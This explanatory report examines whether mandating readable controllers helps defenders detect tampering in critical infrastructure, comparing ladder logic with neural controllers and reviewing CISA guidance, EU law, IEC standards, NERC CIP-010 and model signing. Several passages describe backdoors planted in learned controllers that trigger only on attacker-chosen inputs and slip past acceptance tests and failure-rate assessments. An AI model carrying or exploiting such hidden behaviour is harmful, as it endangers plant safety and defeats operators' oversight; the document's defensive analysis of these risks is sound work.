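# Does requiring legible controllers help defenders detect tampering in critical infrastructure?

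## Controllers, tampering and what legible means

Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants depend on controllers, the devices or programs that read sensors and operate pumps, valves, breakers and motors. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. For decades they have written the behaviour of controllers as explicit rules, which another engineer can open and read. Some plants have begun to use learned models for part of the work. A learned model's behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation and is stored as a file of numbers.

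The shift matters for security because attackers tamper with controllers, meaning they make unauthorised changes to what a controller does. A legibility mandate would allow only readable controllers in a given role. Whether it would help defenders notice tampering, and work out afterwards what the tampering did, depends a good deal on where the readable logic sits in a plant and what other evidence the plant keeps.

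### The parts of a control system

Sensors measure things like level, pressure and temperature, and actuators, such as valves and pumps, change them. A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the two. It is a rugged computer that reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, usually many times a second. *Programmable Logic Controller Forensics* (Ahmed, Obermeier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a gas pipeline, where the PLC opens a valve when the pressure passes 50 pounds per square inch and lets gas out until the pressure drops to 40.

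Engineers write the PLC's program on a separate computer, the engineering workstation, with software from the PLC's manufacturer. Many use ladder logic, a language that draws each rule as a rung in a diagram resembling an electrical circuit. The workstation saves the program in a project file, along with signal names, engineers' comments and hardware settings, then translates the program and loads it into the PLC. The version people read in the project file can come to differ from the version in the PLC, so an investigator first has to establish what the PLC is running.

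Operators rarely look at either version. They monitor the plant and give commands through a display called the human-machine interface. A database called the historian stores past readings, but it is of limited help to an investigator. Ahmed and colleagues point out that it keeps no copy of the PLC's logic or of its firmware, the built-in software underneath the program. If the PLC keeps its own logs, they record process upsets rather than security events, and new entries soon overwrite old ones.

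Hazardous plants add a safety system. This is a separate controller, often with its own sensors and valves, whose only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when it passes some limit. It should work even when the main controller is wrong.

### A tank and its pump

Suppose a pump fills a water tank and a sensor reports the level as a percentage of full. The pump must stop when the level reaches 90%. In words, the rule is to run the pump if the operator has asked for it and the level is below 90%, and otherwise to stop it. In structured text, one of the standard PLC languages, that takes one line:

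`PumpRun := OperatorRequest AND (Level < 90.0);`

A separate safety switch cuts power to the pump at 95%, whatever the PLC does. A real program would also check for a dead sensor and set a lower level at which the pump may restart, like the pipeline's 40 pounds, so that the pump doesn't switch on and off repeatedly around the limit. But even one line shows that the limit is written in the program as a number, next to the name of what it limits.

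A neural controller has no such line. Say that engineers train a small network in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the tank full and penalising it for running the pump at 90% or above. The network takes two inputs, the level x₁ and the outflow x₂, and feeds them to 16 hidden units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then adds up what the units produce, using a second set of weights:

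score = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + bⱼ), for j = 1 to 16

If the operator has asked for the pump, it runs whenever the score is above zero. The code that does this arithmetic is short and readable, and would be the same for any network of this shape. The network's behaviour comes from 65 numbers: 32 input weights w, 16 offsets b, 16 output weights v and the constant c. None of them has to be 90, because the limit exists only as the combinations of level and outflow at which the score crosses zero. After training, the score might cross zero at 90% for ordinary outflows and at 88% or 91% for an outflow that the simulator rarely produced.

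### Where learned models work today

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including those of six other countries, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It sorts established and potential uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into layers. At level 0 (field devices), sensors mostly supply data for training models elsewhere. At level 1, which includes PLCs, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that classify conditions for tasks such as spotting anomalies, balancing loads and holding a known safe state. Models at level 2 are used to detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, and those at level 3 predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language models appear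 mainly at levels 4 and 5, the business networks.

Most of this is advice that a person decides whether to act on. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes a typical recent product, a set of agents for Emerson's Ovation control system that help operators resolve problems faster. CISA treats models that directly influence control differently, because trouble can escalate before an operator notices it, and advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

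Some plants let learning agents control equipment directly instead of only giving advice. The clearest documented case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, reported that several coordinated agents there "directly and autonomously" control the removal of acid gas from the raw gas. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and checked their reliability. It then connected them to the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions still applied, and introduced them in three phases. In the first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa was still carrying out a detailed evaluation when it published these results.

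The same technique went on sale a year later. Yokogawa released a new version of its CENTUM control system on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives more detail, but it deserves some caution because AI agents wrote it and no person read it before publication. It reports that the learned model runs as a block inside the field controller, and that operators follow it from their usual screens as they would an ordinary control loop. It traces the method to a 35-day trial in early 2022, in which the AI controlled two valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant. It also reports that the plant then officially adopted the method and needed 40% less steam to hold a liquid level than under manual control. H2Tech's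 *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025) also records the official adoption at a chemical plant, but not the figures.

Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, is a kernel method. Kernel methods store what they have learned as numerical weights, but not in the layers of a neural network, so these controllers are not strictly neural. The difference is small for someone trying to read them, because there is still no line that contains the limit.

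The evidence for other cases is thinner. In 经济参考报's *深度智控* (2026), an interview in a Chinese economic newspaper, the founder of Shendu Zhikong describes learned models, trained together with physical equations, in closed-loop control of industrial systems and data centres, where the model's output goes back to the equipment without waiting for a person. The founder says that a data centre project in 2021 raised efficiency by 22% to 28%. For water, Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* announces a "continual learning" layer that optimises treatment plants alongside their existing controls, but it reports a 2026 product launch rather than results from service. Kowal's *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (2026) reports an experiment in which Princeton researchers let an AI system control fusion plasma, with a decision every 20 milliseconds. Hydrocarbon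 Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) covers Honeywell's work for the petrochemical company Borouge, but "autonomous control room operations" could mean software that moves valves or software that helps the people who do.

Nearly all the performance figures here come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. They are good evidence that learned models now control valves in working plants, but weaker evidence of how well the models perform or how widely they are used.

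### Legible, explainable, transparent, verifiable

A controller is legible if a competent engineer can work out from its program what it will do, in the time available. The tank rule easily meets this definition. Legibility depends on who is reading and how long they have, so the same program may be legible to the engineer who maintains it but not to an outside investigator, or legible over a month but not over a night shift. The definition allows software tools that the engineer has reason to trust.

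Explainability is narrower. In its guidance, CISA uses the word to mean making the reasoning behind individual AI decisions understandable to users. For the tank network, an explanation might be that the pump stopped at 14:05 mainly because the level was high. Yokogawa's new system has a similar feature. According to Le Fil IA, its software sensor, which estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, displays how much each variable contributed to the result. This is useful to an operator who doubts a reading, but it does not let anyone work out what the model would do under conditions it has not encountered. Nor can it reveal hidden behaviour that has not yet appeared, because there is no output to explain. CISA calls it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for operational technology.

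Transparency is openness about how a system was made and how it runs. If a supplier published the training data, the simulator and all 65 weights, the tank network would be fully transparent, but its limit would be just as hard to find. Some controllers are legible but not transparent, such as a ladder program that any engineer can read but whose supplier does not say who wrote it.

A controller is verifiable with respect to a stated property if someone can show, by proof or exhaustive checking, that the property always holds. For example, a computer can check the property "The pump never runs at 90% or above" for the tank network, because the score is made of straight-line pieces and the computer can examine each one. So a controller can be verifiable without being legible. But verification covers only the properties somebody thought to state. An engineer reading a legible program may notice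 a line that shouldn't be there, which no one would have written a property about.

Four awkward cases show where the definition bites.

At ten seconds a line, reading a 10,000-line ladder program once takes about 28 hours, not counting the time needed to trace how one rung sets a signal that another uses. That is too long during an incident, so the program as a whole is not legible, even though each line is readable. It may still be legible for a narrower question, because an engineer can search for every rung that writes to a pump's output and read only those, or compare the program with a trusted older copy and read only the differences.

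A rule-based controller is not legible if the source of its compiled program is lost and only machine code remains. It still counts as rule-based because people wrote its behaviour as rules. Cook (2023), in *Anomaly diagnosis in industrial control systems for digital forensics*, extracted application code from working PLCs, and the code from one model came out as raw hexadecimal. A specialist may recover the logic from that, without the names and comments, but probably not while operators are waiting to restart the plant. A mandate that asked only for "rule-based" controllers would allow such a program. To exclude it, the mandate would have to require operators to keep the source and be able to show that it matches what is running.

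A small decision tree is legible even though no person wrote it. A decision tree is a learned model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the level is below 90% and whether the outflow is above some value. With three tests on each path, it has at most eight outcomes, which fit on an index card. With twenty tests on each path, it could have over a million outcomes and would not be legible.

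The very small network is the hardest to classify as legible or illegible. If it has a single unit, which computes 90 minus the level and runs the pump when the answer is positive, it is the original rule in another notation. The version with 16 hidden units is harder to understand. Each unit draws one straight line across the chart of level against outflow, 16 lines cut a chart into at most 137 regions, and inside each region the score follows one simple formula. An engineer with a computer could list all the regions and probably understand them in a day or two. With twenty inputs instead of two, the same 16 units raise the number of possible regions to 65,536. Networks therefore become illegible because of their size, and quickly as they grow. A workable mandate would have to set a limit on size or, better, a test of whether engineers can predict the controller's behaviour within a fixed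 time.

### What an investigation has to answer

After something goes wrong, investigators of a suspect controller face five questions:

1. Did the controller change?
2. Was the change malicious?
3. What did it do?
4. When was it made, and by whom?
5. What can the operator safely restore?

Post-incident detectability is how well investigators can answer the five questions, above all whether someone altered the controller and what effect that had. Legibility affects some of these questions much more than others.

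Defenders can detect that a controller has changed without understanding how it works. An integrity check compares what the controller is running with a known-good copy, usually by using a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. This works as well on a file of model weights as on ladder logic. The check requires a trusted copy and a way to read what the controller is running, and Ahmed and colleagues found in 2017 that investigators had no technique for acquiring a PLC's firmware and working memory over the network. A model that keeps learning in service is harder to check because its weights also change during normal operation.

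Malice is harder to establish, because engineers change programs legitimately and equipment breaks. Cook built a method that uses data from the PLC's own memory to separate cyberattacks from system faults, and tried it on a physical testbed modelled on a water treatment plant. It scored at least 0.97 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The result suggests that the device's behaviour can provide much of the evidence without anyone reading its logic, though a real plant is harder than a testbed with scenarios chosen in advance. Defenders must still tell a malicious edit from a careless one by an authorised engineer, and the wording of a legible change may help them do so.

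Legibility helps most directly with working out what a change did. If the tank's 90.0 has become 97.0, an engineer can see it and say what follows. The program doesn't show when the change happened or who made it. That information comes from workstation records, network traffic and access logs, and if a plant keeps none of them, readable logic will do little to help it find out.

To restore service, operators need a copy of the controller that predates the tampering, and some confidence that it does. CISA recommends that operators maintain a known good state for AI-enabled systems, log inputs and outputs for forensic analysis, and keep a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

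### Tampering before and after acceptance

The value of a known-good copy depends on when the tampering took place. If someone alters a controller after acceptance, when the operator tests it and takes it into service, an integrity check can expose the change by comparing the controller with the accepted version, even if nobody can read either version.

That comparison cannot detect tampering that happened before acceptance. If a supplier's employee, or an intruder in the supplier's network, puts unwanted behaviour into the product, the operator stores the altered version as the good one and every later fingerprint matches. The operator then has to find the problem by reading, testing or verifying the controller itself. In principle, legibility helps most here, because a reader can notice a strange rule without having a clean copy.

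Learned models also give an attacker more places to interfere before acceptance, including the training data, the simulator, the training process and the finished weights as well as the code. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate data and models to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures, and it tells operators to ask suppliers how AI is embedded in their products and where the models come from. At a plant like Fadhili, where the agents learned in a simulator before controlling the plant, the operator also has to trust the simulator. A worry specific to neural networks is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. Ordinary acceptance tests are therefore unlikely to trigger it.

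Retraining makes the two periods harder to separate. Each time a supplier delivers new weights, the operator is in effect accepting a new controller. Comparing it with the old known-good copy shows only that the weights have changed, which is expected.

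## What rules and standards ask of controllers

In December 2026, none of the main laws and standards for industrial controllers in the European Union and North America required a controller to be legible. An operator could use a learned model to control a pump even if no engineer could predict its behavior from its weights. Rules for particular sectors, such as nuclear power, may be stricter.

Existing rules and guidance contain four kinds of duty. Readable-logic duties require someone to produce the program in a form people can understand. Duties to explain outputs require the supplier to make individual results understandable to the user. Logging duties require a record of what the system did, and tamper-evidence duties require a record of changes to the system itself. Only readable-logic duties come close to requiring legibility. A neural controller can meet the other three about as well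 as a ladder program can.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The official document that comes closest to discussing legibility is voluntary guidance that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate issued on 3 December 2025. They issued it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

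CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology lists lack of explainability among the risks. If people can't follow how a model reaches its decisions, they will find it hard to diagnose errors, correct them or audit the system. CISA expects this to lead to longer recovery times, harder troubleshooting, lower availability and risks to safety. It treats manipulation of models as a separate risk, for which it recommends secure development, careful integration and testing. The guidance does not present readable models as a defence against tampering.

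To address poor explainability, the guidance says operators should "where possible" explore interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow, or tools that make decisions easier to understand. This is little more than a preference, since CISA leaves open whether such tools are good enough for operational technology. When the NSA (2025) announced the guidance, it listed six key mitigations, including human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms, but not interpretable models.

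The advice on forensic logs is firmer. CISA tells operators to make AI decisions traceable in these logs and to give the AI an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. An investigator could then distinguish the model's commands from those sent through an operator's account, but the log would not show whether someone had altered the model before it sent a command.

Voluntary guidance can still have effects through contracts and lawsuits. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that future contracts may focus more on safety disclosures about models and on the customer's control over AI features. It also warns that poor explainability will make incidents harder to analyze, because courts and regulators will have to establish cause and fault when nobody can reconstruct the model's decision.

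### Readable logic

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, comes closest to a legal duty to make controller logic readable. It covers machines with a drive system and moving parts, such as waterworks pumps and compressors, but not transformers or high-voltage switchgear, so much of the electricity grid falls outside it. The consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers to supply the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if a national authority makes a reasoned request and needs it to check compliance. It defines source code as the currently installed version, in a form "unambiguous and understandable to humans", so an out-of-date project file would not meet the requirement.

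The duty still falls well short of a legibility mandate. It covers safety software but not ordinary control software, and it doesn't give the plant's operator or an incident investigator a right to the code. It also doesn't exclude neural networks. The manufacturer of the tank network could arguably comply by handing over the code that does the arithmetic, even though the network's behaviour would stay hidden in the weights. An authority might demand more under the words "programming logic", but it is unclear what else a manufacturer could usefully provide.

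The regulation lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning among the products that need stricter assessment. If the manufacturer chooses type examination, one of the available procedures, an independent body examines the design before sale. The body must also approve later modifications that may affect compliance, so a retrained model could need fresh approval.

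Functional safety standards deal with programming languages more directly. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas. IEC 61511 classifies languages by how much freedom they give the programmer. A fixed program language only lets the engineer set parameters. A limited variability language, such as ladder logic or function blocks, offers a restricted set of operations. A full variability language, such as C, can express almost anything. IEC 61511's rules for application programs cover fixed and limited variability languages. Programs written in a full variability language must meet the more demanding software requirements of IEC 61508.

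This steers safety systems towards programs that plant engineers can read, but its purpose is to reduce design errors, and it restricts the notation. Function blocks can do all the arithmetic that the tank network needs, so an engineer could write the whole network in a limited variability language without making the network's 90% limit any easier to find.

IEC 61508 does not clearly forbid learned models either. Its 2010 edition advises against "artificial intelligence fault correction" at the highest three of its four safety integrity levels. That advice concerns software that decides how to respond to faults, and it predates most of modern machine learning. The IEC was preparing a new edition in 2025, so the treatment of AI may change.

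ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, was an attempt to fill this gap. It classifies AI technology by how far engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it, from fully to not at all. Technical reports contain no requirements, but in 2025 the same standards bodies were drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that was meant to include some. CISA noted the lack of AI standards written for operational technology and warned that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that critical infrastructure needs.

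The IEC standards are voluntary but gain force when contracts or regulators rely on them. For instance, US workplace safety inspectors accept the American version of IEC 61511 as recognised good practice.

### Explanations of outputs

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to make outputs understandable. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 13, suppliers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A display like the one in Yokogawa's software sensor might partly meet this duty without making the model legible. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI decisions that affect them, but it exempts critical infrastructure systems.

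None of this applied to plants in December 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties; the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the articles on logging, transparency and cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

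The amendment did narrow the definition of a safety component. AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation or performance optimisation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the waterworks replaced its separate 95% safety switch with a neural network, that network would clearly be a safety component. The network that runs the pump is a harder case, because its supplier could argue that it only saves energy and that the switch prevents any danger. Whether the logging and transparency duties apply would then depend on what happens if the network fails. Many learned controllers now on sale are marketed as saving steam or electricity, so this boundary will probably matter a good deal.

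Systems already in service on the start date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a supplier retrains a model every few months, how long the exemption lasts will depend partly on whether new weights count as a significant design change.

### Logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events relevant to monitoring the system in use. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep the logs for at least six months.

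These logs would help an investigator reconstruct what a controller did, but six months of logs may not be enough if someone altered the controller long before anything went wrong. The Act also sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the supplier of a pump controller can decide whether to record a fingerprint of the weights each time the system starts.

The amendment stopped the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to AI that forms part of a machine. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers who follow the AI Act's technical standards are presumed to comply.

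In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the delay. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. In their view, technical standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

The gap is narrower than the forklift example suggests. From January 2027, the safety requirements on EUR-Lex cover control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour or logic. Manufacturers must enable these systems to record data on their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. But the data is kept only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and the forklift driver would have no right to see it. It is also unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if the manufacturer trained it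 once and then froze it.

### Evidence of tampering

The duty most useful to someone investigating a suspect controller is in point 1.1.9 of the same requirements. Machinery must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software and of any change to the software or its configuration. It must also be able to identify, at all times, the installed software it needs to operate safely. Point 1.2.1 adds a log of interventions and of safety software versions. The log covers five years after each upload, but again only to show compliance to an authority.

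This duty, like an integrity check, works as well for a neural network's weights as for ladder logic. It helps investigators establish whether and when a controller changed, but not what the change did.

In *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), CECIMO (the association of European machine tool makers) and other industry groups asked for a delay to match the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital product security whose main duties start in December 2027. They argued that the requirements were unclear and that the supporting standards would arrive too late. The July 2026 amendment did not grant the delay. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, describes the standard EN 50742 as the first framework for protecting machines against safety-related manipulation, and as a way to meet both points.

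The AI Act focuses on preventing tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour and, where appropriate, to include measures to detect manipulation of the training data or of pre-trained parts. The Act is the only binding text considered here that addresses interference with a model before it enters service. Under the amendment reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a supplier can meet these requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act under certain conditions.

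Owners and operators of North America's high-voltage grid must already check some systems for unauthorised changes. The requirement comes from CIP-010, a mandatory standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). As of 2025, they had to keep a baseline for systems with a high or medium impact on the grid, listing the firmware or operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. They had to authorise and document any departure from the baseline, and check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

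The regular check applies only to high-impact systems, which are mostly in large control centres, so it does not cover most controllers in power stations and substations. The baseline also does not list control logic or model weights. A company may treat them as custom software, but if it records only a version number, the check might miss an altered limit inside a program. NERC was revising the standard in 2025, so the current wording may differ.

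CIP-010 was the only binding instrument in the following table whose duties for controllers already applied in December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | Which of the four duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary | Recommends logs and, where possible, interpretable models and explanations | Published December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Explanations of outputs; logs; some detection of manipulation | In force, but duties for critical infrastructure start 2 December 2027 |
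| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law | Evidence of tampering; logs; readable logic for authorities, safety software only | Applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary, but regulators and contracts rely on them | Favour readable languages for safety functions; no general duty of legibility | In use; IEC 61508 was under revision in 2025 |
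| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative only | None | Published 2024; successor in draft in 2025 |
| NERC CIP-010 | Mandatory for the North American high-voltage grid | Evidence of tampering, through baselines and change records | In force; under revision in 2025 |

### Forms a legibility mandate could take

The drafters of a real mandate would have to settle on a test of legibility, then decide how much of a plant must meet it.

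The narrowest requirement would apply only to safety functions. At the waterworks, the switch that cuts power at 95% would have to be legible, but a neural network could still run the pump below that level. Lawmakers could make this change by modestly amending existing rules. The EU, for example, could stop accepting learned safety components under special assessment and require legible source code for safety software. A plant like Fadhili could keep its learning agents, because separate safety functions protect it. This requirement would not help an investigator who suspected tampering with the agents themselves.

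A legibility mandate for all control would cover every device that commands a pump, valve, breaker or motor. It would rule out the agents at Fadhili unless someone could turn what they had learned into readable rules. Drafters would have to define where advice ends and control begins. A model that recommends a new pressure setting gives advice if an operator considers each recommendation, but it is in effect a controller if other software applies the setting automatically. Drafters would also have to avoid banning "AI" as such, because CISA counts ladder logic as a form of AI that doesn't use machine learning, and a ban under that definition would remove readable programs along with neural ones.

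The third possibility is to make legible control the default and allow exceptions. An operator who wanted a learned controller would have to show that a legible one could not do the job adequately. CISA already advises operators, but does not require them, to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI. A regulator could attach conditions to each exception, such as a known-good copy of the weights, regular integrity checks, logs that the operator's own investigators can use, and a legible fallback controller. It would also have to decide how long an exception lasts and whether retraining ends it. The Machinery Regulation is a possible model, since its type-examination certificates expire after at most five years and modifications that may affect compliance need additional approval.

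## Three views on requiring legible controllers

A legibility mandate is one way to deal with tampering. Operators could instead rely on integrity checks, which detect changes to a controller whether or not anyone can read it, or on independent protection, which limits the damage whatever the controller does. The arguments for all three approaches are well developed, but they mostly address other problems. The best-known case for readable models is largely about courts and hospitals, the case for signing models is about software supply chains, and the case for independent protection is about sabotage of digital equipment in general. Applying these arguments to a learned pump controller takes extra steps, which are sometimes the weakest part of the case.

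### Require legibility

After an incident, investigators have to establish what the suspect logic does before the operator can judge the damage or restart with confidence. An engineer can check readable logic against the plant's purpose, even without a known-good copy. A limit of 97% in the tank program, for example, makes no sense when the safety switch acts at 95%. An engineer can't check a neural controller's weights this way. On this view, a plant that installs a neural controller gives up evidence that it can't recover later, and a regulator has good reason to prevent that.

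Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the general argument for readable models. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. Level, flow and pressure readings are this kind of data.

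Her example closest to infrastructure is a project to predict electrical grid failures across New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. The most accurate predictors were small models built on meaningful variables.

Rudin also objects to keeping the black box and explaining it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when. This problem is worse for tampering because a backdoor affects very few inputs, so the simpler model could match the original 99.99% of the time and miss the backdoor completely.

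A legibility mandate would not have to rule out learning. Rudin describes methods that learn short lists of rules by looking for the model with the lowest total of two terms:

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of conditions

λ is how much accuracy the designers will give up to remove one condition. Suppose one list of rules for the tank's pump has 5 conditions and gets 4% of the examples wrong, while another has 20 conditions and gets 2% wrong. The better list is the one with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the number of conditions. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.09 and 0.22, so the short list is better. With λ at 0.001, they are 0.045 and 0.040, so the long list is better. The best list can be very hard to compute, but one method for finding it took under a minute to produce three rules for predicting rearrest. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary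 tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

Rudin suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that the stronger rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from entering areas where machine learning might benefit society. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, opposing black boxes in high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and expressing doubt that they ever are.

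It is unclear how far this applies to controllers. Rudin's evidence comes from models that make separate predictions, whereas a controller acts continuously and each action changes the next reading. The savings reported for learned controllers also don't show whether a readable controller could do as well. The 40% steam saving at the Japanese chemical plant, for example, was relative to manual control. Rudin's weaker rule would produce a comparison with readable controllers for modest effort, so it is attractive even to someone unsure about a mandate.

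Her main concern is also with honest mistakes, not sabotage. She answers the argument that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. She argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that a good credit score should improve only when someone becomes more creditworthy. That answer doesn't work for a pump, because no redesign will make an intruder's aims match the operator's. Legible logic informs attackers as well as defenders, so an intruder who reads the tank program learns where the limit is.

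The functional safety tradition also supports requiring legible controllers. IEC 61508 advises against AI fault correction at its higher safety levels. Braband and Schäbe explain in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the standard requires a predictable system, and AI that reconfigured a controller after a fault would make it unpredictable. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard is neutral at the lowest level. The tradition also separates random faults, such as a worn-out component, from systematic errors, which are mistakes built into the design. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) describes how developers calculate a probability of failure for random faults but use prescribed working methods to avoid systematic errors. Tampering looks much more like a systematic error because it produces the same wrong behaviour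 whenever the same conditions return, and one ordinary way to find such errors is to have a second engineer read the program.

Braband and Schäbe propose that a learned model could still be acceptable if its behaviour is predictable in a statistical sense. An assessor would treat its errors as random failures and count them against the rate of dangerous failures that the standard permits. The assessor would also have to analyse the model, because a failure-free service record takes too long to build up. They put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest safety level and 300 million for the highest, which is about 34,000 years for a single controller.

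This is a serious challenge to the view that a controller must be legible to be safe, but it doesn't address tampering. A failure rate describes how a model performs on inputs that normally occur. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the inputs that trigger it, so a tampered network could have an excellent failure rate until someone used the backdoor.

Practitioners have given readability a lower priority than this argument would suggest. *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now* (Fluchs, 2021) describes how a group of engineers and security specialists compiled a list of programming practices that make PLCs more secure. They left out useful practices whose only security benefit was more readable code, although they recognised that readable code makes incident response easier. Twelve of the 20 practices they kept aim at integrity, meaning that the logic, stored values or signals are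 what they should be. But the group was improving programs in languages that engineers can already read, so its decision doesn't imply that a plant could do without readability. The group judged only that a little more of it was worth less than other measures.

The best objection to the legibility view is that reading the logic is never enough, because the reader also needs something to compare it with. A reader can see in the program that the tank's limit is 97%, but needs the tank's design to know that 97% is wrong. Many settings have no obvious correct value. If a valve waits seven seconds before closing instead of four, a reader may not know which is right without the old program or the engineer who chose the number.

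Defenders of legibility can reply that reviewers compare the program with things outside it: design documents, the equipment itself and the memory of people who work there. An intruder would find it hard to alter all of them. This reply is convincing for large changes like the 97% limit, but less so for the valve, where the records may be incomplete and the staff may have changed.

### Rely on integrity checks

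The case for integrity checks depends on the claim that most tampering alters a controller the operator has already accepted. If so, comparing the controller's fingerprint with that of the accepted version will reveal the change as reliably in weights as in rules. The operator can then reload the accepted version and work out later what the change did.

Software companies have developed this idea for AI, where it is called model signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a common format for it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The producer computes a fingerprint for each of the model's files, lists the fingerprints and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the list. An intruder could alter the weights and change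 the list to match, but could not sign the new list without the private key.

The list can include configuration files and training data as well as weights. Configuration matters a good deal for a controller. If a settings file sets the wrong scale for the tank network's level readings, the pump may stop at the wrong point even though every weight is unchanged.

The timing of signing and checking also matters. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend that producers sign a model during training and that users check it every time they use it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, points out that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication, in which case a signature added at publication would cover the altered version. It advises users to verify the signature right after download and,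 ideally, again just before the model loads into memory.

Signatures also help with retraining, where comparing the weights shows only that they have changed. CoSAI describes signed statements of provenance, in which a named party attests to the process and inputs that produced a model. If each new version of the tank network came with a signed statement covering the simulator and the data, the operator could distinguish a supplier's scheduled update from an intruder's change. The operator would still have to trust the supplier, but would know whom to ask about the update.

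Configuration baselines apply the same approach to whole systems, as NERC's CIP-010 does for the North American grid. One requirement in a later version of that standard, *CIP-010-5*, concerns authorising changes that alter how cyber security controls behave. That requirement may not cover a new limit in a turbine's program, which changes how the turbine behaves but doesn't alter any security control.

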